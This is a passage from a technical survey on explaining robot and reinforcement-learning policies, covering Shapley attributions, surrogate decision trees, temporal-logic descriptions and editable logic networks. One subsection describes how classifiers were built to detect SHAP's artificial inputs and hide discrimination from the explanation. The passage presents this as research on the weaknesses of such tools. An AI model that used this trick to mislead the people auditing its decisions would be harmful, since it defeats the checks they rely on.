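However, the match depends on the type of failure and on the policy being a simple weighted sum. If sensor 2 gets stuck at −1 instead, the action with c = 5 is 11. With a neural network, a Shapley value also averages over cases in which other readings are hidden, so feeding the faulty reading to the policy is a better way to find out what a particular failure would do.

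The choice between conditional and marginal attributions also matters for spurious cues. Conditional attributions would credit the blue mat even if the policy ignored it, because the mat's colour predicts the robot's action in the demonstrations. Marginal attributions can distinguish a policy that uses the mat's colour from one that ignores it, but they require running the policy on pairings that never occurred in the demonstrations, such as a blue mat with a request for milk.

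### KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, works for any policy that someone can run. Instead of following orders, it computes v for many sets of features and looks for the attributions whose sums match the results best. For each set C, it compares v(C) − v(nothing) with the sum of the attributions in C, and minimizes the weighted squares of the differences. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the weight of a set with *k* of the *n* features as proportional to

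(n − 1) / [ N(k) × k × (n − k) ]

where N(k) is the number of sets of that size. The attributions also have to add up to the full difference.

With two sensors, both one-sensor sets have the same weight, so KernelSHAP minimizes (v₁ − φ₁)² + (v₂ − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. For c = 5, marginal filling gives v₁ = 6 and v₂ = −5, which add up to 1, so φ₁ = 6 and φ₂ = −5 fit exactly. Conditional filling gives v₁ = v₂ = 1, and the closest pair that adds up to 1 is φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.5.

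In practice, KernelSHAP returns (6, −5), which differs from the answer its definition implies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that KernelSHAP's definition uses conditional averages, but its algorithm draws hidden features from the marginal distribution.

DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the structure of the neural network. It runs the network on the current input and on a reference state from the background, then passes the difference in output back through the layers. In a layer that computes weighted sums, each input's contribution is its weight times its change. Where the network applies a nonlinear function such as tanh, DeepSHAP multiplies by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. It averages the results over the reference states.

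For the two sensors, the reference states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so each reading differs from its reference by 0 or 2, on average by 1. With c = 5, DeepSHAP gives 6 × 1 and −5 × 1, which matches the marginal result. If a tanh then limits the action to the range from −1 to 1, the exact marginal attributions become about (0.88, −0.12), but DeepSHAP gives (4.57, −3.81). Both pairs add up to 0.76, so the usual check would not reveal the error, even though no sensor could shift the action by 4.57 when the action's whole range is 2. Computing exact values for a few states would reveal such errors.

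### A robot arm and a lever

In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a small robot arm to turn a lever to a requested angle. The policy had 20 inputs, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the distance from the gripper to the base of the lever, and the lever's current and requested angles. Its four outputs moved three joints and opened or closed the gripper. After training the policy in two simulators, they ran five episodes on the real arm, used four as background data for DeepSHAP, and explained the policy's actions in the fifth.

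SHAP ranked the two lever angles as the most important inputs, followed by the horizontal and vertical distance to the lever. This made sense to the researchers, but they were surprised that the joint angles contributed so little, since three of the outputs move those joints. They suspected that this was because the inputs were correlated, while SHAP had treated them as independent.

The inputs were closely related. On the real arm, the lever's base stayed in one place, so the joint angles fully determined the gripper's distance from it, much as one sensor determined the other in the example. The low scores might still have been correct if the policy had learned to infer the arm's position from the distances. DeepSHAP's approximation could also have distorted the scores. The study did not feed the policy false joint angles while keeping the distances unchanged, a test that would have helped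 to decide between these explanations.

An attribution can only reflect changes that occur in the background states, which causes another problem with the fixed lever. The position of its base was also an input, but it was the same in every background state. Replacing it with a background value therefore changes nothing, so its exact attribution is zero, even if moving the lever would make the arm miss it completely.

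In a second study, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) reduced the inputs to eight and compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP. They specified that the joint angles determine the gripper's distance from the lever, and that these in turn affect the lever's angle. They then explained three moments from the real arm's runs, when it pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

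Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. At the pulling moment, the two distances made up over half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the four outputs. Remman and colleagues concluded that the causal version can agree better with human intuition. But the joint angles got more credit partly because the researchers had placed them early in the causal order, so credit for the distances passed back to them. Agreement with intuition is also evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, which the study did not test by changing the readings.

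Causal SHAP did not always match intuition either. At the moment of grasping, it ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, which the researchers found curious because grasping the lever depends on its position. The software also required them to specify causal links that don't exist. They had to put the requested angle somewhere in the causal order, although it affects none of the other inputs, and let the joint angles affect the gripper's opening.

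Marginal attributions are a better guide for a failure analyst deciding which reading to check for a fault. Causal attributions come closer to showing how the elbow's position influenced the movement, including through the gripper's distance from the lever, provided that the assumed causal links are correct.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Many earlier studies left it unclear what they were explaining. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets, each with its own version of v. Explaining behaviour means dividing up the probability of an action. Explaining outcomes means dividing up the policy's expected reward, based on how much that reward would fall if the policy had to act on partial information in the current state. Explaining predictions means dividing up an estimate of the expected reward while the policy still acts on full information.

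The example is a vehicle that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but turning left leads to the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. Each turn subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the expected score is 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

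| Target | Attribution to direction and to distance, first junction | Attribution to direction and to distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Outcome (expected points) | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction (estimated points) | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

Beechey and colleagues fill in hidden features conditionally, using the states that the policy actually visits. Direction and distance always go together on this route, so they share the credit equally, like the two sensors. Without a sign, the vehicle would choose the correct turn half the time. The sign raises this probability by 0.5, or 0.25 for each feature. At the first junction, the choice of turn doesn't affect the outcome because both turns are equally good. At the second, guessing would reduce the expected points from 9 to 4, so each feature gets 2.5. The predictions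 are half a point below the average estimate of 8.5 at the first junction and half a point above it at the second.

If the colour of the mat on the grocery table makes the arm take a different path to the same bottle, the colour affects the arm's behaviour but not the outcome. An approver might accept this, but would not accept a colour that changes which item ends up in the basket.

Mistaking prediction attributions for explanations of behaviour or outcomes can hide important inputs. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays optimally always draws. Every square therefore gets a prediction attribution of zero, including the two that the opponent has marked in a row. The outcome attributions are highest for those two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the third. Beechey and colleagues note that several earlier studies applied SHAP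 to reward estimates, and warn against reading the results as explanations of behaviour.

A feature's behaviour attributions also provably average to zero over all the states that the policy visits. In the two-sensor example, the conditional attributions are 0.5 each at (1, 1) and −0.5 each at (−1, −1). Summarizing a feature's importance over a whole shift therefore requires another measure, such as the average absolute value of its attributions.

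In theory, the framework extends to continuous commands, like those of a robot arm, by explaining the average command. But the worked examples are all small puzzles and games with a fixed list of actions. The paper omits a continuous example because it would have required estimating how often each combination of readings occurs. That estimation is also the main practical obstacle to computing conditional attributions on a real robot.

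### Training a network to supply the attributions

The largest game in which Beechey and colleagues illustrated all three targets was a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as the feasible limit for exact calculation. To go beyond that limit, Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the attributions. One network learns to predict the policy's output when some features are hidden. A second learns to produce attributions that fit those predictions, using the same weighted squared error as KernelSHAP. After training, the second network computes the attributions for a new state in a single pass, which would be fast enough for a live display.

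On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. In a separate test on simple grid worlds, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. Training on versions of Mastermind with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states still converged after about the same number of steps. Nobody could compute the exact values at this size, so a low training error there shows only that the second network's outputs closely match the first's.

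An explanation network can also become outdated as the policy it explains changes. When Beechey and Şimşek trained both at the same time, attribution errors jumped whenever the policy improved quickly, unless they updated the explanation network at least 10 times per policy update. A factory that retrains its robot would therefore have to retrain the explanation network too, or the operator's screen would show attributions for an older policy.

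In another test, the researchers removed the first network and trained the second on individual sampled states instead. This halved the total training time and made the attributions more accurate. But FastSVERL has so far handled only fixed lists of actions. The researchers also describe continuous states as a key challenge, because recorded data cover them only sparsely.

### A controller for compressed air

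*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner et al., 2025) applies SHAP to a policy with a few meaningful inputs, which suits the method well. The policy is designed to control three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air. Its inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand up to 25 seconds ahead, and the current level of each compressor. The policy has not yet run the real compressors, but in a simulation based on about two weeks of factory data, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller on a representative day.

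The pressure had the largest attributions, usually followed by the first forecast value. Low pressure and high expected demand raised the compressors' output, and high pressure lowered it. A process engineer can compare these attributions with how the plant should work, which is much harder to do with attributions for the pixels of an image.

The researchers also ranked the inputs using gradients. The ranking was similar to SHAP's, except in one version of the controller, where only SHAP placed the level of one compressor above the first forecast value. They also fixed the pressure, varied the forecast demand and recorded the policy's output. The output rose with demand and, with three compressors, jumped at certain points, as if the policy were switching on another machine. This test gives the best evidence of the three methods because it directly shows what the policy does when an input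 changes.

Bezold and colleagues computed attributions for the sum of all the compressor commands, which can hide opposite effects. If a change in pressure raises one compressor's command by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, pressure's attribution for the sum is zero. An engineer who wants to know why a particular compressor started needs a separate attribution for that compressor's command. A robot arm's commands also need separate attributions, because the sum of a shoulder command and an elbow command has no useful meaning.

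They also explained a policy after only five rounds of training. The level of one compressor ranked highest, and they concluded that attributions are informative only once a policy has learned something sensible. But the poor policy may really have depended on the wrong input, in which case the attributions were faithful and would have alerted an engineer to the problem. They could have tested this by changing that compressor's level and watching how the policy responded.

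### Do the numbers measure importance?

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor general measure of a feature's importance, whichever method is used to fill in the hidden features. The marginal method runs the policy on input combinations that never occurred in training, where its behaviour may have little to do with what it learned. For a robot arm, this might be a set of joint angles paired with a gripper position they make impossible. The conditional method avoids such combinations, but it needs a model of how the inputs are related and can assign importance to inputs that the policy doesn't use.

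The objection to the marginal method is weaker for robots than for many other systems, because a broken sensor produces the kind of impossible combination that the method tests, and an approver needs to know how the policy would respond. The objection is still serious when an analyst is explaining an ordinary movement with all sensors working, since the 6 and −5 in the example come entirely from situations that didn't occur.

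Conditional attributions also depend on how finely an engineer divides the inputs. If the robot gets a third sensor that always agrees with the other two, the attributions change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Sensor 1 now seems less important, although the robot acts as before. The engineer can reduce this problem by grouping inputs that carry the same information and giving each group one attribution. Kumar and colleagues discuss using causal knowledge to decide which of several related inputs gets the credit, but they consider the method's sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

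Shapley attributions are also harder to interpret when inputs are multiplied. Suppose a command is the product of two independent inputs that each average zero, and their current values are 0.1 and 10. The command is 1, and each input gets an attribution of 0.5. The equal split is reasonable in that removing either input would make the command zero. But an engineer can't see from it that raising the first input by 0.1 would double the command, while raising the second by 0.1 would barely change it.

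A Shapley explanation also compares the action with an average, which may be an action nobody would expect. If an arm passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average sideways command is zero, which would take it straight into the obstacle. The attributions then explain why the arm went left rather than straight ahead, but the operator wants to know why it didn't go right. Using a single reference state instead of the whole background helps. For example, if the reference is the same table with a request for milk, the attributions explain why the command differs from the one the robot would have given for milk.

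According to two other papers, Shapley values can be misleading even when computed exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. A feature is relevant here if it appears in at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, there are true-or-false functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Shapley values therefore aren't guaranteed to reflect relevance, but these results don't show how often the problem occurs in trained policies, and the second paper leaves it to further research to determine which functions are affected.

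### Models built to fool SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the artificial inputs to hide discrimination. They started with classifiers that decided only by a person's race or sex, then added a detector for the kind of mixed-up inputs that SHAP creates and switched to a harmless rule whenever it found one. The classifiers still discriminated in most real cases, but SHAP's attributions mainly came from the harmless rule's outputs.

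On data about criminal defendants, this removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking in 84% of cases when the harmless rule used one unrelated feature, and in 67% when it used two. The detector sometimes misclassified real people as artificial inputs, so the altered classifier did not always agree with the original. The two agreed on 91% of new cases in this dataset, and on 75% and 80% in two others. LIME, another method that learns from altered inputs, was easier to fool.

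These were classifiers for tabular data, and a robot maker would need a reason to do the same deliberately. But the two-sensor example shows how something similar can happen by accident. Nothing in normal operation determines c, so two training runs can produce robots that behave identically but have very different marginal attributions, even if nobody intends to deceive. An approver who receives only a supplier's SHAP charts can't rule out either deliberate manipulation or an accident of training.

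Filling in removed features with realistic values makes this attack harder, because the detector has fewer strange inputs to recognize. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to build a defence into the explanation method. A simpler safeguard for a robot is to put the blue mat on a real table and ask for milk, because the camera image is then genuine.

### The cost for images

An image of 256 patches has 2²⁵⁶ possible sets of patches, which is too many to test, and even sampling is slow. One random order of the patches takes 257 runs of the policy, or about 20 seconds at the 0.079 seconds that π0.5 took per run in the tests with blurred images. A hundred orders would take over half an hour for a single camera image, and the results may still be noisy. FastSVERL could in principle avoid this delay, but its largest test had only 36 features.

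Grouping pixels into objects makes the calculation feasible. The eight movable objects on the grocery table (six groceries, a basket and a mat) form 2⁸ = 256 sets, so a failure analyst could compute exact attributions in about 20 seconds if one way of hiding each object is enough. A program also has to find the objects' outlines, and hiding them creates the same problem with strange images as other masking tests. The result would probably be more useful than a heat map, because an engineer can check a claim such as "the mat contributed 3 centimetres of the movement to the left" by removing the mat.

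### Why one attribution doesn't reveal a plan

Suppose the arm has just begun to swing left, and it might be heading for the butter or going around the butter to reach the milk. The supervisor sees that the target's position contributed 0.3 to the current elbow command and the joint angles contributed 0.1. Together, these contributions put the command 0.4 above the average, but they don't predict the next command, which will depend on readings the robot hasn't taken yet. The policy may not contain a plan. A network that only maps each state to an action can produce a smooth path around an obstacle because each movement leads to a state in which the next movement makes sense.

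Outcome attributions account for the future, but they summarize it in one number. At the second junction, they show that the sign is worth 5 points to the vehicle, but not where the vehicle will go after the turn. Beechey and colleagues caution that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

Plotting the attributions over time doesn't solve the problem either, because each point on the curve explains one command by itself. Bezold and colleagues made such plots for their compressors while slowly varying the demand or the pressure, and the curves showed which input mattered at each stage. Their network also has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, but the attributions cover only the current inputs.

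A display of the action chunk is more useful to a supervisor who wants to know where the arm is going. An engineer can also compute attributions for the gripper's position at the end of the chunk instead of for the first command. To look further ahead, someone has to run the policy in a simulator from the current state and see which item the arm picks up. Repeating those runs with a different mat or request would show which inputs change the choice.

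## Turning a trained network into readable rules

A Shapley attribution explains one command in one state, whereas a rule such as "if the gripper is empty and the named item is in view, reach for it" covers many states, including some the robot hasn't encountered. In distillation, engineers try to extract such rules from a trained network by training a second, simpler policy to imitate it. This surrogate policy may be a decision tree, a formula or a logic program. People can read it, but it explains the network only if the network behaves the same way.

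### From recorded runs to a decision tree

1. Choose the inputs that the rules may mention, such as the requested item, the distance from the gripper to each item, and whether the gripper is empty.
2. Let the network control the robot, and record each state together with the action the network chose.
3. Fit the surrogate to these pairs.
4. Let the surrogate control the robot, run the network on the states that the surrogate reaches, add the network's choices to the data, and fit again.
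5. On new runs, measure fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action, and task return, the total reward that the surrogate earns when it controls the robot.

π0.5 took 0.079 seconds per run in the blurring tests. At that speed, labelling 100,000 states would take a little over two hours, which is practical for a failure analyst.

A program fits a decision tree by trying every input and every cut-off and keeping the split that best separates the actions. Suppose that in 100 recorded states the network moved the arm 60 times and closed the gripper 40 times. A split at 2 centimetres from the item might put 56 "move" states on one side, and 40 "close" and 4 "move" states on the other. Mixing is commonly measured as one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action, which here falls from 0.48 before the split to a weighted average of 0.07 after it. The program repeats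 this within each group, and every final group, or leaf, predicts its most common action.

The choice of data matters as much as the fitting. If the recorded runs always pair the blue mat with a request for ketchup, as the demonstrations did, the tree "if the request is ketchup, reach for the ketchup" and the tree "if the mat is blue, reach for the ketchup" both have a fidelity of 100%. The fitting program can't distinguish which rule the network follows, and it can't produce the mat rule at all if nobody listed the mat's colour as an input in the first step. The fourth step doesn't help either, because the surrogate never changes the mat. To tell the two rules apart, someone has to record runs with swapped requests.

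### Correcting the tree where it goes wrong

Without the fourth step, a tree learns only from states that the network visits. If it swings the arm slightly too far, it soon reaches positions for which it has no examples, and its next choices may be worse. DAgger, an older method of imitation learning, introduced the correction. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that it produced much larger trees than necessary, because it treated all mistakes alike. Their method, VIPER, gives each state *s* a weight:

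weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

V(*s*) is the expected reward from state *s* onwards when the network controls the robot, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward if the network first takes action *a*. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action. High above the table, the best action might lead to 10 points and the worst to 9.8, a weight of 0.2. With the gripper around the bottle, the best action might still lead to 10 points but the worst to 0, a weight of 10. VIPER draws the second state 50 times as often when it builds the training set for the next tree. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

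Bastani and colleagues proved that, with these weights, the reward lost by imitation grows in proportion to the length of the run if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states. The earlier bound for DAgger could grow with the square of the length. The proof doesn't strictly cover decision trees, which lack a mathematical property it needs, so VIPER uses the weights without that guarantee.

VIPER worked well on small problems. Trees of under 1,000 nodes played the video game Pong perfectly and balanced a pole on a cart, but their inputs were positions and speeds, not pixels. A tree of 999 nodes has 500 leaves, and so 500 rules. An operator can follow one path through it but can't keep the whole tree in mind. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so some of that size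 is avoidable. Some networks are also hard to approximate with a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a bad approximation results in a policy that performs badly.

VIPER would be harder to apply to a VLA because a policy trained by imitation has no estimates of future reward to supply the weights. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability when such estimates are missing, but a flow-matching decoder doesn't readily provide that either.

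### What an agreement score leaves out

Even a surrogate with 99% fidelity will probably disagree with the network at least once during a five-second reach. An arm that updates its command 20 times a second takes 100 steps in that time. If disagreements are independent, the chance that the surrogate matches the network on all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 95% fidelity, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

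In practice, disagreements tend to cluster in particular situations rather than occur independently. Runs with no disagreement are therefore more common than the formula suggests, but in some situations the surrogate and the network disagree nearly every time. Once the surrogate chooses a different action, it ends up in a different state than the network would have, so a fidelity score measured on the network's own runs no longer applies.

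A rule can also match the network at almost every step and still fail because it misses a rare but necessary action. If the gripper has to close at one step in 100, the rule "never close the gripper" matches the network 99% of the time, but the robot never picks anything up. Bastani and colleagues constructed a case where counting disagreements ranks two policies in the wrong order. One policy earns nothing, even though it differs from the network at only a handful of steps, however long the run. The other differs at a fixed share of all steps because it takes a different route, but that route earns almost the maximum reward.

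For an arm with continuous commands, someone also has to decide how close two commands must be to count as the same action, because two elbow commands almost never match to the last digit. A generous tolerance can raise the measured fidelity to almost any level.

### SILVER and its search for boundary states

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, proposed SILVER, which uses Shapley values to select the states it learns from. It computes these values for every recorded state and uses them to group the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then looks for states whose values are equally far from two cluster centres, assumes that these states lie on the boundary between two actions, and fits a linear formula to them.

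For a pole balanced on a cart, with a network trained by the DQN algorithm, the result was

f = −0.5*x* − 0.687*ẋ* − 1.09*θ* − *θ̇* − 0.018

where *x* is the cart's position, *θ* is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their speeds. The cart gets a push one way when f is positive and the other way when it is negative. An engineer can check this rule with a pencil, and it balanced the pole about as well as the networks did.

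SILVER was built for problems with two actions and a few meaningful inputs. With more actions, a state can lie near several clusters, and its position no longer determines its action label. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, therefore ran the network on each boundary state and used the output action as the label. But they kept only one boundary state for each pair of actions, which left 36 states for learning the whole policy in Ms. Pac-Man, a video game with nine actions.

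Their results already showed that a surrogate's fidelity to its network did not reliably predict its return. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly, while one for Road Runner agreed in only 54.7% and scored higher than the network it imitated.

### ReShap and the lander that flew too well

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states. It records 1,000 episodes of the network's play and fits the surrogate to all the states visited. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which inputs matter. Because they don't affect the surrogate, the method is ordinary distillation despite its name. ReShap also omits VIPER's correction, so the surrogate never learns from states that it reaches but the network doesn't.

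Qian and colleagues tried three kinds of surrogate on networks trained with three algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. Besides the two video games, they used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags.

Return of each surrogate, in per cent of the network's return:

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
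| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The A2C networks for the two video games are missing because they output the same button press in every recorded state. Even a tree with a single leaf imitates them with 100% fidelity, so a perfect fidelity score can mean very little.

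Linear regression failed because it treats the action's number as a quantity to predict. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If similar states call for the left engine half the time and the right engine the other half, the regression predicts the average, 2, which fires the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate weighted sum for each action and choosing the action with the highest sum.

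A surrogate's higher fidelity to the network does not guarantee a higher return. On LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return.

The formula earned 198.4% of the network's return, so it is a different and better controller. That is useful for landing a spacecraft, but it makes the formula a poor guide to the network. This network was one of the weaker ones, and a failure analyst would want to know what it does wrong. The formula can't show them, because it largely lacks whatever flaw halved the network's score. The gap in score must come from the 27% of states where the two disagree, or from states that only one of them reaches. The tree isn't a trustworthy account of the network either, because the two differ in more than a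 fifth of all states, evidently including some that matter a great deal.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. That makes sense for choosing rules to replace the network. Fidelity matters more for choosing rules to explain it, although neither measure is enough.

### Rules about nameless numbers

The LunarLander trees are easy to read because their inputs are physical quantities. One path in the PPO tree amounts to the rule "if the lander is sinking faster than 0.1 and its rotation speed is at most 0.02, fire the main engine". An engineer can judge whether that rule is sensible and how it might fail.

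The trees for the video games are harder to interpret. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and the tree branches on those. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0.00) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. These comparisons are readable, but nobody knows whether feature 13 has to do with a ghost, a wall or a pellet. A tree for the grocery robot would have the same problem if it branched on numbers from the vision encoder.

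Qian and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to put such paths into sentences. For this example, the output was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while the other two features fell below theirs, which repeats the path in more words. The output also described the agent as highly certain in this state. The evidence was that the network had chosen action 7 in 75,899 of the 76,141 recorded states at that leaf, but this proportion measures how uniform the leaf is, not how certain the network was in any of those states.

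The printed trees also stop after three levels, while the fidelity and return figures are for the full trees. Three levels of branching can lead to at most eight different actions, and Road Runner has 18. The printed tree is therefore a simplification of the surrogate, which is itself a simplification of the network.

To test whether people understand the rules, Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action it would choose for each of four sets of feature values. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked for a trust rating from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

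But an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even in a state where the network would do something else. Someone could get full marks by comparing three numbers with three thresholds, so the task shows whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they understand the network. A high trust rating for the tree would likewise be no reason to trust the network.

The four questions don't fit the published tree either. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12 (6,187.522, 765.015 and 6,892.513 in the second question). The published tree starts with feature 13, so nobody could get past its first branch with these values. The questions fit the tree from Qian and Zhao's 2025 paper, which branches on features 12, 4 and 2 with thresholds in the thousands. In that tree, the second question's values lead to action 7. The participants probably worked with that older tree, which was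 fitted to 36 boundary states, or with one much like it. If so, their answers and ratings aren't evidence about ReShap's trees. The 2025 study used the same task with 30 people who all had training in reinforcement learning, so they were very different from shop-floor operators.

### Describing whole runs in temporal logic

A tree gives an action for each state, so it can't easily express that the arm always visits one place before another. Signal temporal logic can, because its formulas are about whole runs. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) uses this formula to set a robot a task:

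◇[0,5] goal ∧ □[0,5] safe

The diamond means "at some moment", the square means "at every moment", and the brackets give the time interval in seconds. The formula means that the robot is at the goal at some moment in the first five seconds and is safe throughout those five seconds.

Each run also gets a score, called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. Suppose "goal" means the gripper is within 2 centimetres of the basket's centre, and "safe" means it is at least 30 centimetres from the nearest person. In one run the gripper comes within 0.5 centimetres of the centre, a margin of 1.5 centimetres, and never gets closer than 34 centimetres to a person, a margin of 4 centimetres. The usual score is the smaller margin, 1.5.

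Weighted signal temporal logic attaches a weight to each part of a formula. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2021) uses these weights to express importance and priority. Under this definition, the weights change a run's score but not whether it satisfies the formula, so a run that comes too close to a person still violates the formula, however small the weight on safety.

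Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, start with a trained policy and generate a formula that describes its behaviour, with weights that show which conditions matter most. They argue that earlier methods produced formulas that were too long, inconsistent, or too loose to give real insight. Their method filters out unhelpful predicates (true-or-false statements such as "the gripper is at the basket"), discourages complicated formulas during training, and then repeatedly prunes what is left. In three simulated robot environments, the resulting formulas were more concise, consistent and strict than those of other methods, and classified runs at least as accurately.

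Strictness is the most interesting of these qualities for an approver. "At some moment in the first 20 seconds, the gripper holds a grocery item" is true of nearly every run on the grocery table, including all those where the robot fetches ketchup instead of milk. "If the request is milk, the gripper holds the milk within 20 seconds" is stricter, and a single run with a swapped request can refute it. But strictness can't make up for missing data, so the stricter formula also looks true in runs where mat and request always agree.

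A formula that holds in every run still describes only what the robot does, not why. That may be enough for a live supervisor, because a program can check the formula while the robot moves and raise an alarm when the score approaches zero. A failure analyst who wants to know which input made the arm move the wrong way will have to go back to the interventions.

### Rules that an engineer can edit

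Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, use a network whose units behave almost like the words "and" and "or", so that it can be translated into a logic program. It can learn a task directly, as the hybrids in the next section do, or imitate another network. Each input lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and a unit computes

*y* = tanh(Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|*w*ᵢ| − Σ|*w*ᵢ|)

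With δ = 1 the unit acts as "and", and with δ = −1 as "or". Suppose there are two inputs, each with a weight of 6. For "and", β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh gives an output of almost 1. If one is false, the sum is 0 − 6 = −6, and the output is almost −1. For "or", β is +6, so one true input is enough to bring the output close to 1. A weight of −6 applies "not" to its input.

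After training, an algorithm extracts the rules in four steps. It removes every connection the policy does not need, rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, removes unneeded connections again, and writes each unit as a rule. If the policy's choices are nearly certain, the result is an ordinary logic program. If they are partly random, each rule lists the probabilities of the actions. Baugh and colleagues call the extracted rules a close approximation of the network, because rounding can change the policy's behaviour slightly.

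If a policy has no randomness, an engineer can also translate its program back into a network, and so repair the policy by editing a rule. No other method so far has allowed this. Suppose the extracted program for the grocery robot contained the rule "reach for the ketchup if the gripper is empty and the mat is blue". The engineer could replace "the mat is blue" with "the request is ketchup" and translate the program back, which sets the weight on the mat to 0 and the weight on the request to 6. If someone then asks for milk on a blue mat, the unit computes 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, and the arm does not reach for the ketchup.

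The repair works only if the faulty rule appears in the program. For policies without randomness, the extraction removes any connection it can drop without changing the robot's learned runs. If mat and request always agree in those runs, it may delete either one, and a program that mentions only the request would look correct even though the original network relied on both. The predicates also need meaningful names. When the input is an image, an additional network creates its own predicates, and an engineer can't tell what "predicate 7" means in a rule, just as a reader can't tell what "feature 13" means in a decision tree.

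### Describing the network or replacing it

An engineer can use the same tree to explain the network while the network goes on controlling the robot, or to replace the network. If the tree replaces the network, what matters is its return and safety, not whether it disagrees with the old network. The logistic regression for LunarLander would be an excellent replacement. If the network stays in control, each disagreement is an error in the explanation, even when the tree's action is better.

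VIPER aims to replace the network with a decision tree. Because a tree is a set of simple comparisons, a program can check it for all possible states at once. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that their tree would never miss the ball in a simplified version of Pong. The checker found a case in which it would, but the proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer. Test play could not have given the same certainty. The proof applies only to the tree and the simplified game, however, and doesn't carry over to the original network, which may act differently in the same state where the checker found the miss.

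Editing a rule in a surrogate that only describes a VLA doesn't change the robot's behavior, so the arm will still fetch ketchup. To fix the robot, the engineer has to put the edited rules in control or retrain the VLA, then test the robot again with swapped requests.

A VLA is hard to replace in this way, because the rules depend on where the milk is and something has to find it in the camera image. One compromise is to leave the VLA in control, run the tree alongside it, and show the supervisor a rule only while the two agree. The supervisor then at least never sees a rule that would have produced a different movement. However, the tree has to match the VLA very closely, because at 20 decisions a second, a tree with 95% fidelity would disagree with it about once a second.

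## Building a controller with a symbolic layer

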